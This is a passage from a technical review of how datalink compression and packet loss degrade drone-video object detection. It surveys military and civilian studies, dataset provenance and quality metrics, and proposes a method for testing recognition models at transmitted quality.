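| 0.8 | 7.5:1 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.4 | 15:1 | 12.5 | 22.3 |

At 15 to 1 compression, a target had to be about 2.5 times as tall in the image as under light compression. Without a stronger zoom, the drone would have to move in to about 40% of its original distance from the target.

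*Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that recognition became significantly worse at 7.5 to 1 compression, and detection at 15 to 1. The averages in the full report suggest that detection also declined at 7.5 to 1, though less.

These averages combine results for groups of ten parked vehicles and for single vehicles, which were much harder to find. Observers found the groups at just over 3 lines, however strong the compression. At a compression ratio of 15 to 1, they found only 76% of single vehicles at any size. Agin and colleagues therefore based their limit on single vehicles and recommended about 2 bits per pixel, a ratio of 3 to 1.

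Haze made no significant difference, which is surprising because quantization easily erases faint targets. But even the haziest targets differed from the ground by about a fifth of the ground's brightness, so the result doesn't rule out quantization erasing camouflaged vehicles.

Swistak (1979), in *Bandwidth Compression*, tested 48 observers on military targets, varying frame rate and bits per pixel together. Reducing the bits per pixel affected detection and recognition, while frame rate had no significant effect on either. This agrees with other operator studies of that period.

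The Army's numerical limits on compression don't carry over to modern video. Its 15 to 1 ratio started from 6 bits per pixel in black and white, so it left 0.4 bits per pixel, about seven times what the example drone stream has. But a modern codec gets far more out of each bit, partly because it copies from earlier frames. The advantage of groups over single vehicles, and of detection over recognition, is more likely to hold.

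### Measuring missiles at test ranges

The Range Commanders Council's missile-marking study of September 2023 is far more favourable to compression. American test ranges work out a missile's position from uncompressed video. Downloading the recordings can keep crews in the field for hours, so the Council wanted to know whether compressed video would work as well.

The study used two videos of a guided rocket's impact at White Sands, one from a fixed camera and one from a camera that followed the rocket. Trained readers marked the rocket in four versions of the videos: uncompressed, losslessly compressed, compressed 10 to 1, and compressed 20 to 1. The encoder used H.264 and coded every frame independently.

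Compression did not increase the readers' error. In the fixed camera's video, the readers were the main source of error, and one was off by as much as 12 pixels. In the other video, the average error was about 16 pixels, which the Council attributed to poor footage in which the rigid rocket seemed to bend between frames and was barely visible in places. The Council recommended H.264 compression at 20 to 1, with each frame coded independently. It advised introducing compression gradually, starting at 10 to 1 alongside uncompressed video.

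That advice is reasonable for measuring a missile, but it doesn't show that a model can find a truck in video from a weak link. The readers knew the picture contained a rocket and only had to mark it. A detector has to decide whether there is a target at all, and the study could not measure missed targets or false alarms. Reader errors of 12 or 16 pixels would also hide a shift of a few pixels caused by compression, yet a 5-pixel shift is enough to make a small target's box count as a miss.

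The bitrates are also far apart. At 20 to 1, the test-range video has roughly 0.6 to 1.2 bits per pixel, depending on how one counts uncompressed colour, while the example drone stream has a tenth of that or less. The Council describes its compression as lighter than usual for streaming. Its video contained large areas of smooth background, which are easy to compress, and it warns that cluttered scenes would give more conservative results. Two videos are also a small sample. The measured error differed slightly even between the uncompressed and lossless versions, which have identical pixels.

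### Do quality scores predict detection?

O'Byrne and colleagues calculated all three quality scores for their 50 surveillance videos, which makes it possible to set them beside the detector's F1.

| CRF | PSNR (dB) | SSIM (dB) | VMAF | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 44.9 | 26.8 | 96.6 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 88.2 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 35.1 | 16.0 | 79.4 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 32.1 | 12.9 | 67.5 | 0.84 |
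| 47 | 29.1 | 10.0 | 53.2 | 0.76 |

SSIM is given in decibels here, and higher is still better. F1 hardly changes between CRF 22 and CRF 37, so a good predictor of detection should hardly change either. However, more than 60% of the total drop in both PSNR and SSIM occurs in that range, compared with 40% of the drop in VMAF. VMAF therefore tracks detection best of the three, though not closely.

O'Byrne and colleagues suggest that detection performance is unlikely to drop much on a video with a VMAF above 80, but they also say that videos above 70 did well on average. No CRF level in the table averages between 67.5 and 79.4, so the table can't be used to choose between these thresholds. O'Byrne and colleagues point out that VMAF was made mainly for entertainment and call for more work before anyone relies on its link to detection performance.

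Averaging VMAF over a flight can also obscure the bad parts, as averaging bitrate can. For the earlier example link, which alternates between 2.32 and 0.12 Mbit/s, VMAF would average 75, above the lower threshold, even though F1 drops to about 0.83.

For individual pictures, quality scores predict detection poorly. In *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment*, Dremin, Kozhemyakov and colleagues (2024) compressed pictures with five codecs and ran YOLOv5 detectors on them. They calculated the rank correlation between each quality measure and the detection results, where 1 means both put the pictures in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Almost 40 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and VMAF, reached only about 0.2 to 0.3.

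This is compatible with the surveillance averages. A detector may still find a car that fills half the picture at a VMAF of 50, yet miss a distant one at 85. Averaging over many scenes smooths such differences into a tidy curve, but an operator has only the scene in front of the camera. Some of the low correlation also comes from objects that a detector would miss at any picture quality.

Dremin and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the detector's average overlap for a whole picture. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.29 to 0.37 with the actual values, because overlap can vary widely between objects in the same picture. The researchers then scored each object separately, which works better but requires knowing where the objects are.

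The location of the damage matters for the same reason. In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) ran 75 models on 2.5 million damaged pictures and compared the results with several quality measures. The table gives rank correlations for object detection. The last column is for RA-MIQA, a neural network they trained to predict how well models perform.

| Where the damage was | PSNR | SSIM | RA-MIQA |
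|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Mainly on the objects | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Mainly on the background | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

In one example from the study, a picture with an SSIM of 0.32 still gave nearly perfect recognition. In another, SSIM was 0.81 but recognition almost completely failed, because most of the damage was on the object. The study included blur, noise, fog and snow as well as JPEG compression, so its correlations are only a rough guide to video codecs. But codecs also damage pictures unevenly, and a skipped block that hides a truck resembles the second example because the damage falls on the object.

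RA-MIQA needs only the damaged picture, so in principle a ground station could run it on live video. But it was trained on everyday photographs, and its performance depends on the task. A version trained for detection reached a rank correlation of only 0.46 when used to predict classification. *ML-CLIPSim* (2026) instead compares the original and damaged pictures using features extracted by CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

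Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment*, likewise argue that a picture's value to a machine depends on the task rather than on how good it looks. The tutorial *Embodied Multimedia* (2026) cites their database of more than 2.25 million annotated samples as evidence that conventional measures correlate poorly with machine performance. The evidence against relying on PSNR or SSIM is therefore fairly strong for ordinary pictures. Targets take up even less of the frame in drone video, so whole-frame scores will probably predict machine performance less well there.

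### If an analyst can read the picture

Without a reliable score, one might infer that a model can use any picture an analyst can read. That inference holds only if the analyst can find the target without help, the model receives the information the analyst used, and the model can use that information equally well.

Finding a target without help is much harder than seeing one whose location is known. Agin and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment that showed only a strip of ground 58 feet (18 metres) wide around a single vehicle. Observers detected every vehicle at the smallest size, 3 lines, but needed 10.5 lines on average when they had to search a wider scene. An engineer who sees a truck in a test clip, already knowing where it is, has therefore learned little about whether anyone would find it on a mission.

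An analyst can also watch the vehicle move, replay the clip and zoom in, and knows what they expect to find. A single-frame detector has only one picture, often shrunken, so it may miss a small vehicle that an analyst can see in the full-size image.

A model can distinguish finer shades of grey than a person can. The Range Commanders Council estimates that people at ordinary displays can distinguish 64 to 128 grey levels, while 8-bit video has 256 and test-range cameras record 12 or 14 bits. When White Sands upgraded its automatic video tracker from 8 to 14 bits, the tracker became significantly better at separating targets from their surroundings. A model might therefore find a vehicle only 2 grey levels brighter than the ground, which an analyst would probably overlook. But coarse quantization erases these small differences first, so the model's advantage is largest in lightly compressed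 video and mostly disappears on a weak link.

A model may perform worse than a person on a damaged picture, even when both have the same information. Wang and colleagues cite work by Geirhos and colleagues in which people recognized objects in degraded pictures more reliably than neural networks, which generalized poorly to unfamiliar kinds of damage. Tiny, deliberate changes that people can't see can also make a network assign the wrong label with high confidence. Slight JPEG compression has also changed the labels that models gave some photographs, though it isn't designed to cause errors.

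The argument is therefore most convincing for a large, clear vehicle in lightly compressed video and least convincing for a single distant one on a weak link. None of these studies tested analysts and a model on the same compressed military video, so the size of the difference is unknown. A negative judgment from analysts is more informative than a positive one. If analysts can't find the vehicle even when they can replay the video, a single-frame detector probably won't find it either, unless a faint contrast survived compression but isn't visible on the display.

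## Whether test data match the transmitted picture

Quality scores and analysts' opinions are poor substitutes for running the model on labelled video and counting what it finds. But the result applies only to video of the same quality as the test video. A model that finds 90% of the vehicles in clean archived video may find far fewer in video sent over a weak link, and the user could not tell this from the test result.

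### What a representative test needs

Test data represent transmitted quality if they have the same codecs, bitrates, frame rates and losses as the video in use, in the same proportions and combinations. The encoder and its settings also have to match, because two H.264 encoders can erase different targets at the same bitrate.

Proportions matter because overall recall is a weighted average:

R = Σ pᵢ rᵢ

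Here rᵢ is the model's recall under condition i, and pᵢ is the share of targets that appear under that condition. If a test has too many targets on a strong link, R comes out too high even though every rᵢ is correct.

Combinations are easier to overlook. Suppose the camera moves half the time, the link is weak half the time, and a model has these recalls:

| | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
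| Camera still | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Camera moving | 0.80 | 0.30 |

In an invented example, recall is 0.70 if the four combinations of still or moving camera and strong or weak link are equally common. If the link weakens exactly when the camera moves, only two of those combinations occur, and recall is 0.60. A test could therefore have the right shares of moving footage and weak links and still give a recall that is off by 0.10. This kind of dependence is realistic. On the long-range flights by Shirey and colleagues, the bitrate changed with the aircraft's heading.

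### Training on one quality and using another

The simplest mismatch is a model trained on clean pictures and used on compressed ones. In Chrabot's radar test, a classifier trained that way lost nearly half its accuracy under strong H.265 compression. Testing on compressed pictures reveals such a loss but doesn't prevent it. If the test pictures are also clean, the score is high because they match the training pictures, even though neither set resembles the video in use.

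The opposite mismatch occurs when developers train a model on recorded downlink video and then run it aboard the aircraft on raw sensor output. The raw pictures are better, but they contain sensor noise that compression had largely removed from the training video, so the model never learned to ignore it. Software may also have converted recorded infrared video from 14 to 8 bits per pixel, which changes how bright a target looks.

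Recorded video can also contain overlaid text or a crosshair. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, warn that a model may use these as a shortcut. For example, if operators usually centre the crosshair on a vehicle, the model may partly learn to find crosshairs, which raw sensor output doesn't contain.

Lenhard and colleagues also trained detectors on one thermal dataset and tested them on another. The results depended strongly on which dataset was used for training. Because the datasets differ in cameras and scenes as well as compression, the results don't isolate the effect of moving from compressed to raw video. But they are a reason not to assume that a loss measured in one direction predicts the loss in the other.

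Changing the codec can affect recognition even if the amount of compression stays similar. JPEG codes every picture separately in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A model trained on JPEG pictures may learn to disregard the edges of those blocks, but its training pictures don't show the image of a moving target left behind in its old position, an error that H.264 and H.265 can produce. Bitrates also don't convert from one codec to another, as Chrabot's results for JPEG2000 and H.265 showed.

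JPEG tests on aerial pictures can therefore understate how much a weak link degrades recognition. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (Varga, Koch and Zell, 2022) tested four families of detectors on three aerial datasets. JPEG quality 90 lowered mAP by about 2.7%, and quality 70 by about 5.3%. On two of the datasets, quality 70 made the files about 93% smaller. If the originals took around 12 bits per pixel, which is typical of lossless colour pictures, the compressed files took about 0.8. That is 14 times as much as the example drone stream has, so the 5.3% loss gives little idea of the loss on a weak link.

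### Compressing an archive twice

Many compression tests take video that a camera has already compressed and compress it again. The result can differ from compressing the sensor's picture once, so these tests can overstate or understate how much compression degrades recognition.

For example, the largest coefficient of the earlier 4-by-2-pixel target has a magnitude of 15.7, and each compression rounds that coefficient to a multiple of the quantization step.

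| Archive step | Test step | Compressed twice | Compressed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 32 | 15.7 → 18 → 32 | 15.7 → 0 |
| 14 | 30 | 15.7 → 14 → 0 | 15.7 → 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 15.7 → 16 → 30 | 15.7 → 30 |

In the first row, a single compression at a step of 32 would erase the target, but the target survives because archive compression has already rounded the coefficient up. The same happens to five other coefficients. The decoded target is then about 30 grey levels brighter than the ground, compared with 12 for the real one. In the second row, archive compression rounds down and removes a target that would otherwise have left a trace. In the third, the archive's step is too fine to make a difference.

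The first compression moves a coefficient by at most half the archive's step. It can change the outcome of the second only if the coefficient lies within that distance of a rounding threshold, and the thresholds are one test step apart. For evenly spread coefficients,

share affected ≤ archive step / test step

An archive step of 4 and a test step of 64 give at most 6%, while steps of 16 and 20 give up to 80%. This calculation assumes that both encoders use the same blocks and that nobody resizes the picture in between, so it is only a rough guide to whether an archive is clean enough for a test.

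Noise causes an error in a more predictable direction. An encoder on a drone has to use bits to encode sensor noise or remove it with coarser quantization steps. In a laboratory test on archived video, the archive's encoder has already removed some of that noise. At the same 0.8 Mbit/s, the second encoder can then use finer steps than the drone's encoder could, so more small targets survive than would in the transmitted picture.

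The baseline is affected too, because the model's score on the archived pictures already includes the loss from their first compression. The "uncompressed" VisDrone pictures that Qi and colleagues compared with compressed ones were probably JPEGs. Varga and colleagues found that JPEG at quality 90 shrank VisDrone's files by only about 25%, compared with 86% for their other two datasets. A likelier explanation than the one they gave, picture content, is that the VisDrone files were already JPEGs.

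Pictures stored in a lossless file format can still contain damage from earlier lossy compression. DOTA-2, a collection of overhead pictures, uses lossless PNG files, but Varga and colleagues noticed JPEG artifacts in some of them because those pictures had been compressed before they were converted to PNG.

### What public drone datasets disclose

*Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes VisDrone as a collection of 263 video clips and 10,209 still pictures from 14 Chinese cities. DJI Mavic and Phantom drones carried the cameras, and the largest videos measure 3840 by 2160 pixels. The paper's overview of the collection gives no codec or bitrate.

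One of these drones, the Phantom 4 Pro, can store H.264 or H.265 video on a memory card at up to 100 Mbit/s, according to iFixit's *DJI Phantom 4 Pro*. The live view sent to the operator is 1280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames per second, as DJI also states. Anyone collecting pictures for research would normally use the video on the memory card.

At 100 Mbit/s, video of 3840 by 2160 pixels and 30 frames per second has 0.40 bits per pixel, about seven times as much as the example stream. Reducing it to 1280 by 720 merges nine pixels into one, so each remaining pixel is based on 3.6 bits of recorded data, which is close to a clean archive. If the VisDrone team recorded at this setting, their largest clips are good source material for a compression test. But an ordinary VisDrone score is computed on the pictures as stored, so it doesn't measure how well a detector works at the example stream's 0.058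 bits per pixel.

Zhu and colleagues took the training and test pictures at different locations with similar scenes and attributes. This split tests whether a detector works at a new location, but not whether it works over a different datalink.

Du, Qi and colleagues (2018) built UAVDT, a second common benchmark, from 100 sequences selected from more than 10 hours of video shot by a DJI Inspire 2. Their paper, *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark*, describes the pictures as JPEGs of 1080 by 540 pixels, taken from video at 30 frames per second. Each picture has therefore probably undergone lossy compression twice, first by the drone's video codec and then as a JPEG, and may have been reduced in size in between.

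The smallest vehicles in UAVDT cover about 0.005% of the frame, or 29 pixels. Du and colleagues sensibly excluded regions with vehicles too small to make out at the video's resolution, since these couldn't be labeled. But those vehicles would be among the first to disappear at a low bitrate, so a compression test on UAVDT underestimates the loss.

*Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, a pilot study from May 2026, uses both datasets. Its H.265 experiments are set at 1280 by 720 pixels and 15 frames per second, which matches the example stream and is much closer to a real datalink than the benchmarks themselves. However, the UAVDT frames are smaller than this, and enlarging them adds 58% more pixels without adding detail. At 0.8 Mbit/s, the enlarged video has 0.058 bits per pixel, which is equivalent to 0.091 bits per pixel of the stored frames. Video from a camera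 that captured real detail at 1280 by 720 would be harder to compress.

Other collections come from the internet. *WebUAV-3M* (2022), a dataset for tracking objects in drone video, has 4,500 videos, 3,617 of them from YouTube. YouTube recompresses every upload, so these videos are certainly not clean. They also differ from video sent over a datalink, because a video site can spend longer on encoding and resend lost data, and the dataset's makers replaced videos they found unsuitable.

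Research on military targets can be even less informative. *Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection*, by Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues, compares three detectors for use on live drone video of military vehicles and people in uniform. It reports that the detectors found between 91% and 96% of the objects in 250 pictures, but doesn't state where the pictures came from, which codec had compressed them or at what bitrate.

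The test used 250 pictures because, by that number, an additional picture no longer changed the average noticeably. This is a reasonable check on chance, since it shows that more pictures of the same sort wouldn't change the result. The detectors could still score much lower on pictures of another sort.

### Thermal datasets and AVID-C

Infrared video matters more to armed forces than to most civilian users, but it is harder to trace how it was recorded and stored. In November 2026, Lenhard and colleagues compared nine public thermal datasets for detecting drones in flight. Most of the cameras used for these datasets point up at a small aircraft, whereas a military drone's camera points down at a vehicle. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how people record and store thermal video than to the detection rates a military drone would achieve.

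Lenhard and colleagues list compression artifacts for five of the nine datasets, but the other four may be compressed too. One of them, *Anti-UAV* (2021), stores its videos at 25 frames per second in MP4 files, which nearly always contain lossy video. The file type doesn't indicate the codec or bitrate. Lenhard and colleagues found documentation of processing limited in general, and only five of the nine datasets have documentation specifying the camera's infrared band.

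Some of the hidden processing could spoil a test of transmitted quality. Export rules limit many thermal cameras to fewer than 9 frames per second, so recording their output at 25 frames per second requires repeating frames. Lenhard and colleagues found repeated frames in the CST Anti-UAV dataset. If a researcher kept only every third frame of such a file to imitate a weak link, most of the frames removed would be duplicates. The tracker would do almost as well as before, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it tolerates low frame rates.

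In another dataset, the sensor was 320 pixels wide but the files are 720 pixels wide. As with the enlarged UAVDT frames, measuring the compression in bits per pixel of the file would make it look harsher than it was.

Lenhard and colleagues trained two generations of YOLO detectors in several sizes. The choice of training data affected accuracy more than the detector's generation or size, and the best detector still missed over 40% of the drones. They didn't isolate the effect of compression. But if the training data matter more than the model, papers that describe the model in detail but barely mention the video's history omit the more important information.

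They recommend choosing training data whose artifacts match those of the intended system, and give compression artifacts as an example of what to leave out. That is right for a detector wired directly to a camera, but one that receives its video over a datalink needs those artifacts in its test data.

A benchmark published a month earlier has the same gap. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, assembled 32,040 pairs of visible and infrared pictures of birds and drones, most of them only 8 to 16 pixels across. A companion benchmark, AVID-C, degrades these pictures in seven ways, each at five strengths:

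- Gaussian, speckle, and salt-and-pepper noise
- Gaussian blur and motion blur
- uneven illumination
- camera instability

The list includes neither compression nor lost packets. Gaussian blur is the closest match because it also removes fine detail, but it softens the whole picture evenly, while a codec damages faint targets most. Added noise has almost the opposite effect to compression. A detector could therefore do well at all 35 settings and still fail on pictures sent over a weak datalink.

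AVID-C's clean pictures have probably been compressed already. They come from footage by Svanström and colleagues, apparently the collection that *SynDroneVision* (2024) lists as the Halmstad data. The Halmstad data is one of the five thermal datasets in which Lenhard and colleagues noted compression artifacts.

Raghavan and colleagues' noise measurements fit this. In the upper third of the frame, which is often sky, they estimated median noise of about 0.03 grey levels in the visible pictures and 0.05 in the infrared ones. At such low values, most neighbouring pixels are practically identical, as they would be after a codec had flattened the sky. Noise reduction in the camera could have the same effect, and Raghavan and colleagues caution that their estimate depends on picture content and doesn't measure the sensor.

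### Footage from Ukraine

The largest known collections of military drone video come from the war in Ukraine, and at least one consists of transmitted video. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, shows commanders the feeds of more than 15,000 drone crews. *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in December 2024, describes how the team behind OCHI began to store the video that the drones sent back, and had 2 million hours of it by then. This video had already crossed a datalink when it was stored, so it includes any damage the link caused.

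The report gives no bitrate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. OCHI was adding 5 or 6 terabytes a day. Two million hours over some 1,000 days is 2,000 hours a day, and 5.5 terabytes over 2,000 hours is about 6 Mbit/s. If crews were flying twice as much in late 2024 as on average, the bitrate would be about 3 Mbit/s.

Even a correct estimate would give the bitrate of the archive, not of the radio link. Software can store a badly damaged 1 Mbit/s picture at 6 Mbit/s without removing the damage, so the estimate doesn't measure picture quality.

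In March 2026, Ukraine launched a portal that gives allied governments and defence companies access to more than 2 million hours of combat drone video, according to *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026). Avengers Labs, a training platform of the defence ministry, offers Ukrainian companies five million frames, according to *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* (Euromaidan Press). *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that an August 2026 agreement lets British companies and researchers train and test models with Avengers data.

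Ukrainian forces also run recognition models on drone feeds. A tool called Vezha searches roughly 50,000 video streams for targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. If its developers trained it on recordings of the same feeds, its training data match the video it processes in use unusually well. But the ministry's Avengers system collects video from security cameras as well as drones, according to ThePrint, and security cameras don't move and need far fewer bits.

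Antoniuk reports that the ministry credits models trained on its data with helping to identify about 70% of enemy targets. This figure does not measure recall on transmitted video, because nobody has a complete list of the targets that were present and the models assist people who are also looking for targets. A target can also be missing from the 70% because no drone flew over it.

In June 2026, the American data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence announced a collection of more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine. Zavadska's *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) covered the announcement. The footage is labelled for aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground, and approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries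 can obtain it. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, stresses that the footage is real, not simulated. He didn't tell DefenseScoop where it came from, and DefenseScoop's article doesn't give its resolution, codec or bitrate.

Real footage can come from a drone's memory card or from a recording made at the receiver. A reconnaissance drone that returns brings back its card, but an attack drone that explodes usually doesn't, so its video survives only if somebody recorded it at the receiver. Kant told DefenseScoop that drones "can quickly be AI-enabled" with the data. Memory-card footage would more closely match the input to a model on board the drone, while receiver recordings would be closer for a model on the ground.

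Received video is also too easy as a test, however realistic it looks, because people label only what they can see in it. Suppose 100 vehicles were in view and compression erased 20 of them. If the labellers mark the other 80 and the model finds 72 of those, its recall appears to be 0.90, but its recall over all 100 vehicles is 0.72. Labelling a clean copy of the same flight would avoid this, but no clean copy exists if the drone never came back.

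Archives of received video also contain little footage from when the link was at its worst, because the receiver had nothing to record when the link failed completely. Even 2 million hours of combat footage can therefore underrepresent jamming unless someone counts the gaps in the recordings.

One small battlefield dataset, *Z-FPV-v1*, is described as useful for studies of robustness under "downlink compression artifacts". It contains pictures of attack drones that wait on the ground for a passing vehicle. The footage came from social media, however, where each repost may have compressed it again, so a researcher can't tell which artifacts came from the radio link and which from the website.

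### Official guidance on testing

The US Department of Defense has issued several documents on testing military AI since late 2024. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out policy and procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) deal with developmental testing. The methods covered in the second guidebook include adversarial and continuous testing.

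Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building a system. Testers can feed stored pictures straight into the model, so they have to choose the picture quality deliberately. In an operational test, typical users run the complete system under realistic conditions. If that system includes a drone and a ground receiver, the video crosses a real link, so nobody has to simulate the effects of transmission.

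It arrives, however, at the quality of that particular trial. A trial at close range and without interference could miss most of the loss.

These documents apply to many kinds of AI system, from autonomous vehicles to software, so the bitrates and loss rates for one type of drone belong in that programme's own test plan. Military video standards are a starting point, but small drones often have lower bitrates than the standards are designed for.

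Project Maven is the best-known American programme for recognizing objects in military imagery. Enabled Intelligence holds a contract worth up to $708 million to label data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and DefenseScoop calls the labelling foundational to the agency's part of Maven. The contract doesn't show whether Maven's test pictures were sent over a datalink, and the article doesn't cover how the agency tests its models.

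### Do armed forces test on pictures that are too clean?

Critics could put the case like this:

1. Military recognition models work on video that a datalink has degraded.
2. Their developers test them on cleaner pictures.
3. The difference is large enough that the models miss targets they found in the test.
4. No later trial brings the problem to light.

The use of recognition software on transmitted video is well documented in Ukraine, where Vezha works on drone feeds. A model on board the aircraft processes the picture before it is transmitted, so the risk is testing the model on pictures that are poorer than those it will receive in use.

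Based on the rate–accuracy curves, the third is likely for people and distant cars on a weak link, but not for a large vehicle on a strong link.

Much of the public research tests recognition on pictures far better than a weak link delivers, including the pictures behind standard scores on VisDrone and UAVDT. The evidence does not extend to military systems, but their developers could have an innocent reason to do the same. Varga and colleagues point out that a dataset should come from the final camera system, but engineers have to choose that system's settings before they have the data. The same is true of the encoder and the datalink, so early tests almost have to use pictures from other systems.

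Developers who test on recordings from Ukraine's OCHI archive are using pictures that a link has already degraded, and missing labels are a bigger concern there than mismatched image quality. Too little is known about the test data for Maven and comparable programmes to say whether they match the transmitted picture.

The lack of published results is weak evidence that armed forces have not tested their models carefully on compressed video. A force that had measured its models' recall at every bitrate would have good reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy could use them to work out how much jamming is enough to hide a tank.

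The fourth claim is uncertain for the same reason, and the history of Gorgon Stare gives some reason to doubt it. The Air Force's own trial exposed the system's faults, and the public learned of them because a draft memo reached the press. Other trials may have found similar faults in recognition models without any memo getting out. Outsiders can read published accuracy figures narrowly. A recall of 0.95 reported without a bitrate and a loss rate applies to the pictures in the test, and a buyer has no basis for expecting it over a weak link.

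## How to test a model at transmitted quality

To report recall at a given bitrate and loss rate, testers need at least two versions of the same scenes, one as the camera recorded them and one as a ground station would receive them. They can then run the same model on both and count the targets it finds in the recorded version but misses in the received one.

### The procedure

1. Record at the sensor, with lossless compression or none. Uncompressed, the example drone stream takes about 75 GB per hour. Lossless compression typically shrinks general footage by a factor of 2 to 3, according to the Range Commanders Council, which leaves 25 to 37 GB. People then label the targets on this recording, including the faint ones that the link will erase.
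2. Log real links. The log needs the bitrate, packet loss and delay, along with the aircraft's position and heading. It also needs short intervals, because a one-minute average would hide a one-second outage.
3. Play the recording into the encoder that the drone carries, with the settings used in operation, and send the result over an emulated link that follows the log. The log and the recording should come from the same flight if possible, because the link often weakens when the aircraft turns.
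4. Check the stream that comes out.
5. Run the frozen model on every version. Frozen means that nobody changes its weights, input size or alarm threshold between versions.

The fourth step, checking the encoded video, is easy to skip. The Range Commanders Council used ffprobe, a free program that reads a video's parameters, to confirm the codec, group-of-pictures structure and compression ratio of its test videos. Xu found that a common H.265 encoder stopped following the requested bitrate below about 159 kbit/s at full resolution, so a tester who trusted the setting would plot the model's accuracy at the wrong bitrate. By default, the same encoder also wrote a 2.3-kilobyte information message with each key frame. At one key frame per second, these messages would take 18 kbit/s, which is negligible at 0.8 Mbit/s but more than a 10 kbit/s link can carry.

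Testers also have to match each received frame with its original, which is difficult once frames go missing. In the *AQUILA* tests, a sequence number embedded in every source frame solved this. If the number is visible, it should be placed where it can't cover a target or give the model a cue.

Freezing the model also keeps people from fitting it to the peculiarities of the test, a subtler error that they will make if they adjust it while looking at the results. Xu's system, which sends short descriptions of events instead of video, answered 74% of questions correctly on the development data, against 60% for a model that watched video compressed to about 100 kbit/s. On data kept sealed until the system was final, the lead shrank from about 15 percentage points to 1, which could be chance. Qi and colleagues wrote down their settings and the comparisons they would report, including what to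 do if the result was negative, and then ran their method once on the drone pictures set aside for testing.

### Three levels of realism

| Test | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding stored files at fixed settings | Lost detail at each bitrate | Changing bitrate, lost packets, delay |
| Emulating a varying link | The encoder's reaction to a changing link, lost packets, delay | Conditions missing from the log; any effect of the stream on the link |
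| Flying with the real link | Everything that happened on that flight | Conditions that didn't occur; exact repetition |

Re-encoding video files takes little work and isolates the effect of compression. The earlier rate–accuracy curves for surveillance cameras and drones all come from re-encoded files. They can show where accuracy starts to fall, but not how well a model performs when the bitrate halves during a turn.

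Torii, Anno and colleagues (2026) demonstrate link replay in *CloudEmu*. They drove 4.8 km through Tokyo, logging three mobile links and the vehicle's position every 50 milliseconds. Their emulator sends prerecorded video through the same streaming software they use in self-driving vehicle trials and imposes the logged bitrate, delay and loss on it. Engineers can change one setting and repeat the drive under otherwise identical conditions.

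The logged delay includes time that the measurement traffic itself spent queuing, so an emulator that limits the bitrate and also adds the full logged delay counts the queuing time twice. Torii and colleagues therefore replace the delay in congested stretches with averages from just before and after them.

*CellTwin* (Wan, Xie and Jamieson, 2026) raises a more serious objection, that replaying a recorded link can overstate its capacity. A 5G base station gives each user capacity partly according to how much data is waiting. Logging tools often flood the link to find its maximum, so they record more capacity than the base station would give an ordinary stream. In one test, a transfer that reached 15 Mbit/s on the live network ran about four times as fast in replay. A similar error with drone video would overstate both the picture quality and the model's recall.

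It is unclear how far this applies to drones. Both case studies that Wan and colleagues use to make the point sent data down to a user's device, whereas drone video travels up to the network. Torii and colleagues cite earlier work showing that uplinks depend much less on the load, but that work introduced CellReplay, the replay tool that Wan and colleagues criticize. The problem should be smaller on a military radio with no other users than on a shared satellite or mobile network.

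A log also contains only the conditions of the flights that produced it. *AQUILA* argues that replaying one flight can't cover the extreme cases, so it uses fixed scenarios built from the low end of its field measurements, such as a 3 Mbit/s limit with a 120-millisecond delay. These scenarios are good for stress tests but don't show how often such conditions occur. For a military drone, the log should include flights under jamming, which the civilian logs lack.

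Live flights avoid the errors of emulation, but nobody can repeat them exactly, as Wan and colleagues say of live networks. They may also be too easy a test. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a camera drone over a commercial 5G network in Turkey and received video at 5.6 Mbit/s on average, but the drone stayed within 100 metres. Good recognition under those conditions would be weak evidence about a small drone at 3 miles, where Shirey and colleagues measured 0.97 Mbit/s.

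The best use of a flight is probably to check the emulator. The drone can record clean video on board while the ground station records what it receives, which gives testers a matched pair from the real link. They can then replay that flight's log in the emulator and see whether the model has the same recall on the emulated video as on the received video. If it does, they have some reason to trust the emulator in similar conditions.

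### Fixing the alarm threshold first

An operator sees only boxes whose confidence score is above a set threshold, and compression lowers these scores. If the threshold is 0.5 and a truck scores 0.62 in the clean picture but 0.44 in the transmitted one, the model still produces a box for the truck, but the operator no longer sees it.

Gandor and Nalepa (2022), in *First Gradually, Then Suddenly*, tested nine detectors on 5,000 everyday photographs compressed at every JPEG quality from 1 to 100. With the threshold at 0.5, precision stayed almost constant while recall fell, with a rapid drop below a quality of 30. Operators who check the boxes they see will therefore find them about as reliable as before, but have no way to notice the boxes that are missing.

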